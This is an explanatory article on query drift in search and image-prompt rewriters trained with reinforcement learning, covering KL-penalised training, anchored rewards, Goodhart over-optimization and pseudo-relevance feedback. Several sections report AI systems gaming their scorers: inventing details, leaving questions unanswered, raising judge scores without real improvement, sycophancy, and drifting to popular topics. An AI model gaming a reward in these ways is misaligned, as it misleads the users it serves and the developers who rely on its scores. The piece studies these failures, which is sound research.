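# Query drift in prompt rewriters trained on downstream scores

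## What query drift is and how a rewriter is trained

A query rewriter is a model that changes a user's query or prompt before a search engine or a generative model receives it. People type short queries, and the documents they want often use different words, so search engineers have for decades added terms to queries automatically, a practice called query expansion. Language models now do much of this rewriting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual operations as paraphrasing the query, spelling out acronyms, adding synonyms, and guessing at an answer and searching with the guess. Text-to-image systems also have rewriters, which turn a few words into a fuller description that tends to produce a better-looking picture.

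A developer can get a rewriter by instructing a language model to rewrite requests. Many developers now also train the model to raise a downstream score, which they compute after the system has used the rewrite. The score may come from the documents that a search returns, from what users click or watch, or from a rating of the final response. A rewrite can raise the score by expressing the user's request better, but it can sometimes also do so by replacing the request with a different one that scores well, which is a form of query drift.

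### One query, from need to score

*WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from short-video search in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. A user types "crepe cake", wanting to watch videos of people eating it. What the user wants to find out or obtain is called the information need, and the typed query expresses only part of it. The rewriter receives the query along with the user's recent searches for cake-eating videos and an older history that includes recipe tutorials. It then produces either a rewrite or a marker for leaving the query unchanged, which is called preservation. Here it writes "how to make crepe cake".

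The search engine retrieves recipe videos. The user watches some of them, or gives up and types another query. The developers turn that behaviour into a score, and the training procedure adjusts the rewriter's parameters to make high-scoring rewrites more probable. If enough people who receive recipe videos watch them, the score rises, and no part of this process records that this user wanted something else. A rewriter for an image generator is trained the same way, except that a program scores the picture generated from the rewrite.

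A search system receives a person's query but not the need behind it. *Information Need and the Beginning of Information Search* explains this gap with a model from the 1960s by the library scientist Robert Taylor, who distinguished four levels of a need, from the one a person actually has to the query they put to a system. Taylor considered the query a compromised form of the real need. Search researchers allow for this when they test their systems. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) sets out the rule that assessors judge a document against the information need, not the query. For example, a page can contain all the words "wine", "red", "white", "heart" and "attack" without addressing whether red wine lowers the risk of heart attacks more than white.

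### Drift and its neighbours

*Improving Automatic Query Expansion* (1998), by Mandar Mitra, Amit Singhal and Chris Buckley, gives the usual definition of query drift as a change in a search topic's focus caused by improper expansion. Their experiments concerned pseudo-relevance feedback, in which a system assumes that the top-ranked documents are relevant and adds terms from them to the query. *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008) has the standard example: if the query is about copper mines and the top documents are all about mines in Chile, the expanded query may drift towards documents on Chile, even without any training on a score.

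Query drift here means a change in a query that moves it away from the user's information need. Some recent papers call it "intent drift". The definition covers more than expansion because modern rewriters also delete and replace words. The crepe cake case shows how query drift differs from several things that look similar.

| Rewrite of "crepe cake" | What changes | Category |
|---|---|---|
| crepe cake eating videos | Supplies the part of the need that the user left out | Helpful departure |
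| how to make crepe cake | Replaces watching with cooking, on the strength of old recipe history | Query drift |
| dairy-free crepe cake recipe | Adds a dietary restriction that nothing in the query or history supports | Hallucination, and also drift |
| crepe cake | Nothing | Preservation, which here leaves the need unstated |

A helpful departure changes the typed query and serves the user's need better. Because the typed query is often poor, distance from the user's words is a bad measure of drift. Suppose a user types "crepe cake" but wants videos of people eating it. The rewrites "crepe cake eating videos" and "how to make crepe cake" both keep the two typed words and add only two or three more, but only the second is drift. A rubric for image prompts in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) marks drift when the new prompt removes or contradicts a style, object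 or attribute that the user spelled out. It allows compatible additions, such as morning light in a picture of a dog. But the rubric works only from what the user typed, so a similar rule for search would miss the drift in "how to make crepe cake", which contradicts neither typed word.

Ren and colleagues define hallucination as adding information that neither the query nor the context supports. They use "intent drift" only for changes that the context supports but that differ from the user's immediate need. Their two categories cannot overlap, so the dairy-free recipe counts only as a hallucination, although it also switches the task. The broader definition counts it as drift too, so drift rates are lower under Ren and colleagues' definition. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026) instead treats hallucination as one cause of drift. A language model invents a passage, and the invented terms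 pull the search towards irrelevant documents. Hallucination does not always cause drift, since a search engine may still find the right article from an invented passage with a wrong date.

Narrowing is harder to classify. *Evaluation in information retrieval* uses the query "python", which could come from someone shopping for a snake or someone learning to program. A rewriter that turns it into "python programming language" has narrowed an ambiguous query to one reading. The same rewrite is a helpful departure for the programmer and drift for the snake buyer. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) found that expanding highly ambiguous queries with a language model reduced recall, and its analysis suggests that the model tends to favour popular readings and omit the rest. Narrowing can also raise the average score. If eight in ten people who type "python"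 mean the language, a rewriter that always picks that reading may score better than one that covers both, even though the other two people get worse results.

All of this assumes that people's needs do not change once they start looking at results. *Evaluation in information retrieval* acknowledges this assumption, and *Models of Information Seeking* includes, alongside the standard model of search, a dynamic one in which needs do change. A user who came for eating videos might see a recipe and decide to bake. Calling the rewrite drift means defining the need as what the user wanted when typing the query. That is a reasonable convention, but it makes later behaviour an imperfect guide to the original need.

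### Scores and training methods

Two measures of retrieval recur in this field. Recall is the fraction of all relevant documents that the search returns. Developers usually compute it over the top results, so Recall@10 asks how many of the relevant documents appear in the first ten. NDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, also takes account of order and of degrees of relevance. For one query and the top k results it is

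NDCG@k = Z × Σ (2^R(m) − 1) / log₂(1 + m), summing over ranks m = 1 to k,

where R(m) is the assessors' grade for the document at rank m and Z is a constant that gives a perfect ranking the value 1. Before that scaling, a document with grade 1 contributes 1 at the first rank and only 0.5 at the third.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model produces an output, a program assigns it a number, the reward, and the training procedure makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. The policy is the model that is learning, considered as a set of probabilities: for each query q it gives every possible rewrite q′ some chance of appearing. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation*, set out the loop for search. The policy writes some reasoning and then a rewrite. A fixed retriever runs the rewrite and returns passages, and a program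 computes a reward such as recall or NDCG from them. An algorithm, in their case proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy, and the loop starts again with new queries. Training aims to maximize the average, over queries and rewrites, of

reward(q′) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically a copy from before this training, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps training stable and the text fluent, but it does not measure whether the rewrite matches the user's need. If the reference model already drifted on some kind of query, staying close to it preserves that drift.

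In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers collect pairs of rewrites of the same query, mark one rewrite in each pair as better, and train the model to raise the probability of the better one relative to the other. They can use a fixed set of pairs, without running the search engine at every training step. They use the downstream score to choose the better rewrite, for instance by preferring the one that retrieved a video the user went on to watch.

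Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) again trains on fresh attempts, but compares them with each other. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, use it to train a rewriter for image prompts. The model writes several rewrites of one prompt, an image generator draws a picture from each, and a program scores the pictures. The advantage of each rewrite is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the first rewrite has an advantage of about +1.4, the middle two have advantages of zero, and the last has an advantage of about −1.4. Training then makes the first more likely and the last less likely. Because rewrites are compared only within their group, training makes the highest-scoring one more likely even if every rewrite in the group has drifted.

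Shekhawat and colleagues also show that this kind of training can settle on one of several equally good options. In a simple navigation task with four equally rewarded regions, standard GRPO produced a policy whose endpoints all lay in one region. When they modified the rewards to favour less crowded outcomes, the endpoints spread almost evenly over the four. The task involved points on a square and no language, so the result is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to expect narrowing even when the reward favours no particular reading of a query.

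### Anchored and unanchored rewards

Drift depends a good deal on what the program compares the outcome with. An anchored reward compares it with the user's original query or need. The recall reward that Xu and colleagues describe is an example. It depends on the original query's relevance labels, which the rewriter cannot alter. A rewrite that drifts to another topic will usually retrieve documents that are not labeled relevant, so its reward falls.

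An unanchored reward scores the outcome alone or against the rewrite, but not against the original query. An example is a score based only on how attractive an image is. Shekhawat and colleagues warn that optimizing attractiveness alone can favour appealing images that drift from what the user requested, so one of the rewards they test combines attractiveness with a check against the original prompt.

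Combined rewards of this kind are older than GRPO. In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), the anchored part is

min(20 × similarity − 5.6, 0),

where the similarity is between the picture and the user's original prompt, as computed by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At a similarity of 0.25 the term costs the rewriter 0.6. At 0.28 the cost reaches zero, and beyond that point greater faithfulness earns nothing more from this term, while a better aesthetic score still does. The anchor is therefore a floor. Training can trade away faithfulness above the floor for looks, at no cost in reward.

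Some rewards compare the picture with a prompt but are still unanchored, because that prompt is the rewrite rather than the original. *SCOPE* (2026) describes an evaluator that scores the picture against the "cleaned prompt", which, according to its description of the pipeline, is the rewrite with its separators removed. If a rewriter turned "three red apples" into "a red apple" and the generator drew one apple, such an evaluator could score the picture as a perfect match. *SCOPE* also puts the original prompt into each group as a reference, and for some prompts it measures how much the rewrite's picture improves on the score of the original's. This comparison does not test whether the two prompts describe the same thing.

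### The question and the comparison that would answer it

Untrained rewriters (those not trained on the downstream score) also drift, so drift in a trained rewriter is weak evidence that the training caused it. Stronger evidence would be that the trained rewriter drifts more than an untrained one. An untrained rewriter is still a pretrained language model, and developers may also have fine-tuned it on examples of good rewrites.

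Let D be the share of queries for which a rewriter produces a drifted rewrite. The change to measure is D after training on the score minus D before it, with the same starting model, instructions, queries and context in both cases. Someone has to judge drift against the information need, using a method separate from the reward, because the rewriter may have learned to satisfy the reward's measure of relevance. Training another version of the model for the same amount on an anchored reward would help to show whether any increase in drift comes from the unanchored score or from further training of any kind.

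Drift should be measured as a share of all queries as well as a share of rewrites. A model that rewrites 40% of queries and drifts in 10% of those rewrites drifts on 4% of all queries. If training makes it rewrite 80% of queries at the same drift rate per rewrite, it drifts on 8% of all queries, but the rate per rewrite doesn't change. Over-rewriting, which means rewriting queries that were better left alone, can therefore increase drift without making any single rewrite worse. Helpful departures from the original query should also be counted, because a rewriter that never changes anything has a drift rate of zero but is useless.

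Published comparisons often have only half of this design. *NeuroPrompts* (Rosenman, Lal and Howard, 2023) compared an image-prompt rewriter with and without its reinforcement learning stage, keeping the rest of the system the same. Adding that stage raised the average aesthetic score of the pictures from 6.05 to 6.27. The paper did not measure whether the pictures still showed what the user had asked for, so drift may have increased, decreased or stayed the same. Xu and colleagues compared trained rewriters with prompted ones, but only on retrieval scores. The trained models wrote queries, while the prompted models wrote imaginary documents to search with, so a difference in scores could come from the format as easily as from the training.

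## Theory: when a higher score pulls a rewrite off topic

Few studies measure drift before and after training, so we work out how the training objective should affect drift. The objective has an exact solution for one query with a handful of possible rewrites.

### Service and bonus

The score of a rewrite q′ splits into two parts:

r(q′) = s(q′) + b(q′).

The service, s, is the part of the score that depends on meeting the user's need. The bonus, b, covers everything else that raises the score. For example, people watch more of a video when its topic is popular. Some questions have answers that are easy to find, so a rewriter can gain by substituting an easier question. Scoring models also give some wordings higher scores than others with the same meaning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which software revised a prompt to raise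 the score given by a language model judge. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The share of the system's explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its real task.

A drifted rewrite outscores a faithful one when it gains more in bonus than it loses in service. A more general condition covers all the rewrites a model might produce. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived it to explain why language models learn to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, but their theorem applies to any bounded trait of an output. Training with a KL penalty makes a trait more common exactly when, among the starting model's outputs, the trait has a positive covariance with exp(r/β). Under light training pressure (large β), the covariance with r itself decides.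 Applied to service, this means that average service changes by about

Cov(s, r)/β = [Var(s) + Cov(s, b)]/β.

Service falls only if Cov(s, b) is below −Var(s). The magnitude of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so this requires the bonus to vary more than the service across the rewrites the starting model can produce. The bonus must also tend to be higher for rewrites that serve the user worse.

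If the bonus is unrelated to service, training still helps the user, though by less than the score suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when service (s) and bonus (b) are independent and normally distributed, service makes up Var(s)/(Var(s) + Var(b)) of any gain in score. If the bonus has four times the variance of the service, only a fifth of the gain is in service. Drift occurs only if raising the bonus tends to lower the service. Popularity can cause this, since moving from an unusual request to a popular topic raises the bonus and lowers the service.

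### The optimum under a KL penalty

Suppose the starting model gives each rewrite of a query the probability p₀, and training can choose any new probabilities p. The training objective given earlier then becomes Σ p·r − β Σ p·ln(p/p₀), and the probabilities must sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each rewrite to zero gives

r − β ln(p/p₀) − β − λ = 0,

where λ is the multiplier that enforces the sum. Solving for p gives

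p(q′) = p₀(q′) × exp(r(q′)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives this derivation and points out that it holds whether the reward comes from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Real training only approximates this optimum. Shapira and colleagues expect algorithms such as PPO to come close when they run near convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

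In this example, which uses invented numbers, the user types "crepe cake" and wants eating videos. Rewrite A is faithful, B narrows the request to one fashionable flavour, and C switches to a more popular topic. The last column shows each score multiplied by the rewrite's fidelity to the original request, which is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C.

| Rewrite | Start | Service + bonus = score | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 | β = 0.1, score × fidelity |
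|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crepe cake eating videos | 70% | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 65% | 13% | 92.5% |
| B: matcha crepe cake eating videos | 25% | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 28% | 35% | 7.4% |
| C: viral dessert videos | 5% | 0.0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 7% | 52% | 0.1% |

Training multiplies the odds of C against A by exp(0.4/β), because their scores differ by 0.4. At β = 1 this is a factor of 1.5, and the probabilities hardly change. At β = 0.1 it is a factor of 55, so C, which began with a fourteenth of A's probability, ends with almost four times as much. C overtakes A once β falls below about 0.15. At β = 0.1, the average score rises from 0.57 to 0.78 while the average service falls from 0.36 to 0.16, so a developer who saw only the score would think the training had succeeded. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the KL term as optional, and without it the optimum puts all its probability on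 C.

Multiplying by fidelity changes the scores to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.09. A now has the highest score and was already the most common rewrite at the start, so the weak penalty lets training concentrate on it. This requires a good measure of fidelity, because a poor one, such as a count of shared words, could introduce its own bonus.

Shapira and colleagues derive a smaller correction, which subtracts just enough reward from outputs with an unwanted trait to stop the trait from becoming more common. Drift can still get worse for users even if its rate stays the same. In the example at β = 0.1, subtracting about 0.27 from the rewards of both B and C keeps their combined share at its starting 30%, but C's share rises from 5% to 18% while B's falls from 25% to 12%.

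### What the penalty protects

The KL term penalizes the rewriter for drifting from its starting model, not from the user's query. Classical query expansion often guards against query drift more directly, with a weight that keeps the original query's words in the new query.

Suppose the starting model were bad, with 5% of its probability on A and 70% on C, and the developers used the fidelity-weighted scores. C would keep about 64% at β = 1 but fall to 10% at β = 0.1. In this case the strong penalty preserves the drift, and weakening it helps the user.

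The penalty limits how far training can inflate a score. If the bonus varies by at most M from one rewrite to another, then by a bound that Wahi sets out, the average bonus can rise by at most M × √(KL/2). In the example, M is 0.8. At β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.007, which caps the rise at 0.05, and the actual rise is 0.025. At β = 0.1, the divergence is 1.1 and the cap is 0.59, which is too loose to be very useful.

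Distance from the starting model is also a poor guide to harm. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all worth 0, one of which the scorer wrongly rates at 1. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 can lower the overrated output's probability to 0.15, with a KL divergence of 0.280. A change with a divergence of only 0.013 can raise it to 0.40.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports something similar in a model trained with GRPO on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. The recorded KL divergence stayed below 0.01, but training logs often average this figure over tokens, in which case the divergence for a whole answer would be larger. A larger comparison also showed a fall in accuracy. Of 320 questions answered before and after training, 141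 went from right to wrong and only four went from wrong to right.

When a reward has no upper limit, the penalty can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can produce extremely overrated outputs just often enough to raise its average score without limit while its KL divergence stays near zero, and its outputs need be no more useful than the starting model's. If error and utility are instead independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises utility indefinitely. Recall and NDCG lie between 0 and 1, which rules out the catastrophic case, but total viewing time has no ceiling unless developers impose one. A ceiling does not prevent ordinary drift, which occurs in the table above even though every score is below 1.

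The penalty may not prevent narrowing either. In the exact optimum, two rewrites with equal scores keep the relative odds they had before training, so training should not favour one reading of an ambiguous query unless the reward does, but real models do not follow this exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained toy models that chose each symbol from the previous one, using a pass-or-fail reward and a KL penalty. At β = 0.02, 99.6% of outputs passed, but their variety collapsed, and the pattern held across eight random starting models. *ARMOR* (2026) found a related problem in language models, where a penalty of ordinary strength let training discard useful ways of reasoning. Raising β to 1.0 held back every departure from the reference model, which would include helpful ones.

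### Goodhart's law and over-optimization

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Gao and colleagues trace its modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, and many of the ideas behind it to earlier work by Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart. Their experiment measured the effect in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and tracked how the large one scored its responses.

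The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score under reinforcement learning followed

d × (a − c × log d),

which peaks at d = exp(a/c − 1) if the logarithm is natural. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike those on which the small reward model had learned, where its scores were less reliable. Larger reward models had a smaller c, so the decline came later. A KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the large model's score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

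True reward does not always rise before it falls. In an example Wahi computes with five outputs, the starting model averages a true reward of 0.31. When the scorer overrates outputs that are rare at the start, true reward climbs to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at β = 0.05. True reward falls from the beginning if the scorer's largest error is on the most common output. A rewriter that seldom leaves the topic before training might therefore improve at first and then drift.

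In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) later found a plateau too. They trained small models against learned scorers and checked them with two stronger reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in score was not matched by the stronger models' ratings, which mostly levelled off without collapsing. Their most useful result for query drift is that the same starting model learned opposite habits from different scorers. Neither scorer checked facts, but one gave higher scores to confident detail and the other to signs of diligence. Models trained on the first invented details in response to 97% to 100% of questions about things that do not exist. Models trained on the second left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, and typically explained how to look the answer up.

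More data makes a learned scorer safer to optimize, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K above about log M gains nothing and risks over-optimization. Their experiments varied M from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that only about doubles the useful K. They selected and reweighted sampled responses without training a policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines from over-optimization with DPO, which has no separate reward model.

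These experiments omit the kind of error that matters most for query drift. Gao and colleagues use another reward model as their standard of quality, and they acknowledge that this setup misses any gap between the labels and what people want. If a click log favours popular topics, for example, a scorer trained on more of that log will learn that preference more accurately.

### The case that anchored rewards prevent drift

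There is a strong argument that none of this need worry developers who train on relevance judgments. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRetrieval*, who also use a KL penalty tied to the initial model, define the retrieval part of their reward as

Metric(R_q′, I_q),

where R_q′ is what the rewrite retrieves and I_q is the ground truth for the original query. As with the recall reward described earlier, a rewrite that leaves the topic loses reward, however popular the new topic is. The bonus is therefore close to zero, so Cov(s, r) is close to Var(s), which is positive. Training should then reduce drift, and a looser penalty should reduce it further.

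An anchored reward of this kind also gives credit to helpful departures, such as a rewrite that shares no words with the query but finds more of the right documents. The reward is fairly safe even when the rewrite reads strangely, because a user who receives the right documents has lost nothing. This argument seems right for a query with one clear meaning and thorough relevance judgments.

It holds only as far as the labels record the need, and the definitions suggest three places where they may not.

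Assessors rarely judge every document. Suppose 20 documents answer a query but assessors have labelled only five, all found by an older keyword search. If the metric counts unjudged documents as irrelevant, a rewrite that finds those five has a recall of 1, and a rewrite that finds the other 15 has a recall of 0. Training then favours the vocabulary and subtopics of the older search.

Rewarding matches to an answer string keeps rewrites on topic less reliably than judging whether documents are relevant. For question-answering data, Jiang and colleagues base the reward on how high the search ranks a document containing the answer. If the question is how many strings a violin has, a page about the four members of a string quartet contains "four" without answering the question. A rewriter that can generate the answer itself can also put it in the query and retrieve pages that contain it in some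 other context.

The labels for an ambiguous query usually reflect one reading. Suppose 80% of the training examples for "python" concern the programming language and the rest concern the snake. A rewrite about programming that recovers 90% of the language documents and none of the snake documents has an average recall of 0.72. A mixed rewrite that recovers 60% of each has an average recall of 0.60. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of the narrow rewrite over the mixed one by 3.3. Training therefore moves the rewriter away from what one user in five wanted, even though the reward is based on every label in the data.

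Random mistakes in the labels are less of a problem. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with an unreliable checker in terms of J, the rate at which the checker passes good outputs minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. Without a KL penalty, training eliminates bad outputs when J is positive and good outputs when J is negative. With a penalty, it settles on a stable mixture of the two. Scattered gaps in relevance judgments lower J but should leave it positive. The larger problem is queries whose labels consistently favour the wrong rewrite, as they do for the person who wants a snake.

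### Language drift in unrewarded text

An anchored reward scores the documents but not the wording of the rewrite. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) examine what can happen to text that isn't scored directly. They study models that write out their reasoning before an answer but are rewarded only for the answer, and define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's text. Language drift differs from query drift because an oddly worded rewrite can still serve the user's need.

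They prove that such a reward sets no upper limit on language drift, unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts. The reasoning can change in meaning as well as style, as long as correct answers do not become less likely. One of their trained models referred to the cost of a dog when the problem was about the cost of grooming it.

Their experiment trained three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school mathematics problems, with five runs for each method. Other language models then tried to guess the trained model's answer from part of its reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were less accurate when the reasoning was learned by reinforcement than when it was learned by imitation. For Qwen, the two were almost the same. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering,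 while Llama and Gemma had to find new ways of solving them. Models from separate reinforcement runs of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble following each other's reasoning, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

Sullivan and Koller prove that the reward permits drift, but not that it causes drift, and their proof does not include a KL penalty. They themselves cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They also prove that limiting language drift limits the achievable reward. But by their definition, a model drifts even if it only becomes more certain of correct answers, so this result does not mean that its reasoning must become unreadable to earn more reward.

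A rewrite is an intermediate step between query and score, much as reasoning is between question and answer. Its wording can vary less freely than reasoning can, because changing the words usually changes what the search engine returns. A rewriter trained on an anchored reward would probably produce odd wording that still finds the right documents. With an unanchored reward, its rewrites can also change the subject. Odd wording that finds the right documents can still cause problems if a person reads the rewrite, if developers replace the search engine, or if a generative model receives the rewrite as instructions.

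### Predictions

- Training on an unanchored score should make a rewriter drift more than the same model did before training. Training on judgments for the original query should leave drift unchanged or reduce it.
- Drift should follow the scorer's particular bonus. Viewing time should favour popular subjects and an aesthetic score should favour attractive ones, even when the starting model is the same.
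- A weaker KL penalty should increase drift under an unanchored score and reduce it under a well-anchored one. If it increases drift in both cases, either the anchor is poor or the theory is missing something.
- Drift should grow most on queries where the starting model already produces both faithful and drifted rewrites. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a yes-or-no trait is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its starting probability, so a model that almost never drifts on a query has little drift to amplify at first.
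- Any drift that remains under anchored rewards should concentrate in ambiguous queries, sparsely judged topics and questions with short, common answers.
- Rewriters trained on retrieval results should develop unusual wording that varies between training runs, and some of their gains should disappear with a different search engine.

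## Search experiments: how often untrained expansion drifts

Decades of experiments on query expansion indicate roughly how much drift to expect without training on a downstream score. They cannot show whether such training adds drift, because none of them compared the same system before and after training. Most of the older experiments tested pseudo-relevance feedback, and most of the newer ones tested language models given only an instruction to expand a query.

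### How feedback builds a new query

Pseudo-relevance feedback runs a search twice. Harman and Buckley (2009), in *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop*, set out the steps:

1. The system ranks documents for the user's original query.
2. It assumes that the top X documents are relevant, although nobody has looked at them.
3. It chooses N terms from those documents and adds them to the query.
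4. It gives all the terms new weights.
5. It searches the whole collection again with the expanded query and shows the user the second ranking.

Developers' choices of X and N differ widely. The systems that Harman and Buckley compared normally used 6 to 30 documents and added 20 to several hundred terms.

The oldest well-known rule for the new weights comes from J. J. Rocchio, who worked on the SMART retrieval system in the 1960s. It treats the query and each document as a list of term weights:

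new query = a × old query + b × average of the relevant documents − c × average of the non-relevant documents.

Rocchio meant the rule for users who had marked some results as relevant and others as non-relevant. Pseudo-relevance feedback instead treats the top X documents as relevant and usually sets c to 0, because it doesn't label any documents non-relevant. Typical values for the other two weights are a = 1 and b = 0.8. The a term keeps the user's own words in the query, and b controls how much the feedback documents can change it.

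The relevance model, which Victor Lavrenko and Bruce Croft proposed in 2001, uses probabilities instead. It estimates which words are typical of relevant documents from the set F of feedback documents:

P(w | R) = Σ P(w | d) × P(q | d) / Σ P(q | d), summing over documents d in F.

Here P(w | d) is the share of document d's words that are w. P(q | d) multiplies these shares for the words of the query, and it is also the score by which the system ranked the document. (Real systems smooth the shares, so that one missing word does not reduce the product to zero.) A document that ranked higher therefore has more influence on the new query. RM3, a version of this model that has become a standard baseline, mixes the estimate with the original query:

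P_new(w) = λ × P(w | q) + (1 − λ) × P(w | R).

The interpolation weight λ is the original query's share of the expanded query. At λ = 1 the feedback has no effect, and at λ = 0 the user's words remain only to the extent that the feedback documents contain them.

### What one off-topic document does

Suppose a user types "apple storage" to find out how to keep apples through the winter. Of the top three documents, one is about home cellars, another about growers' cold rooms, and the third about running out of storage on an iPhone. The word shares in this table are invented, and the last two columns show the relevance model's estimate with and without the iPhone page.

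| Term | Cellar page | Cold-room page | iPhone page | Estimate from all three | Estimate without the iPhone page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| storage | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.243 | 0.200 |
| cold | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.250 |
| iphone | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.129 | 0 |
| cellar | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.150 |
| fruit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.100 |
| backup | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.043 | 0 |

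The shares for "apple" and "storage" multiply to 0.06 for each of the fruit pages and 0.09 for the iPhone page. The iPhone page is one of three pages but contributes 43% of the estimate, so "iphone" gets more weight than "cellar". Rocchio's rule would count the three pages equally and, with b = 0.8, would give both words a weight of 0.08.

Two more documents show how this affects the second search. One is about cellars, with shares of 0.3 for "apple", 0.1 for "storage" and 0.2 for "cellar". The other is about phones, with 0.2 for "apple", 0.1 for "storage", 0.4 for "iphone" and 0.3 for "backup". *A Survey of Automatic Query Expansion in Information Retrieval* (Carpineto and Romano, 2012) gives a general ranking formula that multiplies each term's weight in the query by its weight in the document and adds up the products. With the original query, the cellar document scores 0.20 and the phone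 document 0.15. With λ = 0, the phone document ranks first, by 0.149 to 0.131. With λ = 0.5, the cellar document is first again, by 0.166 to 0.149, and the order switches at a λ of about 0.26. If the iPhone page had not been among the feedback documents, the cellar document would have ranked first at every value of λ.

Carpineto and Romano list other ways expansion can cause drift. A new term may be related to one word of the query but not to the query as a whole, which does more damage when the new term is a proper name. Several terms can also cause drift together, even if each is reasonable on its own. If a system expands "Jennifer Aniston" with "actress", "movie" and "player", a page about a different actress that uses all these words can rank above a page about Aniston that uses none of them.

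### The ranking as evidence of relevance

The iPhone page had the most influence because it repeated the user's words most often. The system treats the top documents as if the user had judged them relevant, which *Better than the real thing?* calls the canonical approach. It thus uses its own ranking as evidence, much as training uses a downstream score as evidence that a rewrite served the user. In both cases, anything else that raises the score also affects the next query. But feedback changes only one query, while training changes the rewriter's parameters, so its errors can accumulate over thousands of updates and affect future queries.

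The top results are weaker evidence than one might expect. In *Breaking the Top-k Assumption in Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, Albishre (2026) examined 97 queries from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared search evaluations, on a collection of about 8.8 million short passages. The ranker was BM25, a standard word-matching formula. On average, 42.6% of its top ten passages were not relevant, even though Albishre counted the lowest positive grade as relevant. For 25.8% of the queries, the first passage was not relevant. Across all 9,700 query-passage pairs, the rank correlation between BM25's score and the assessors' grade was only 0.203.

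The 42.6% figure means that a system with ten feedback passages typically learns from about four non-relevant ones. It is not a drift rate, because a passage that fails to answer a question can still supply good vocabulary for finding one that does. Choosing the ten passages with the highest grades from BM25's top 100 would have cut the non-relevant share to about 10%, but a live system does not have those grades.

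The Reliable Information Access workshop tested how much the non-relevant documents hurt retrieval. In the summer of 2003, 28 people from 12 organizations spent six weeks running seven research systems on the same topics. The main measure was mean average precision. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Average precision for a topic is the average of the precision values at the rank of each relevant document, counting zero for any relevant document the system missed. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all topics.

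In one experiment, participants removed every non-relevant document from the feedback set and let the systems use up to 100 top results. Harman and Buckley report upper limits of 0.292, 0.316 and 0.370 for three systems, which all scored between 0.225 and 0.228 with ordinary feedback. The non-relevant documents probably lowered scores by less than this gap, because the systems learned terms from relevant documents and then received credit for ranking those same documents highly.

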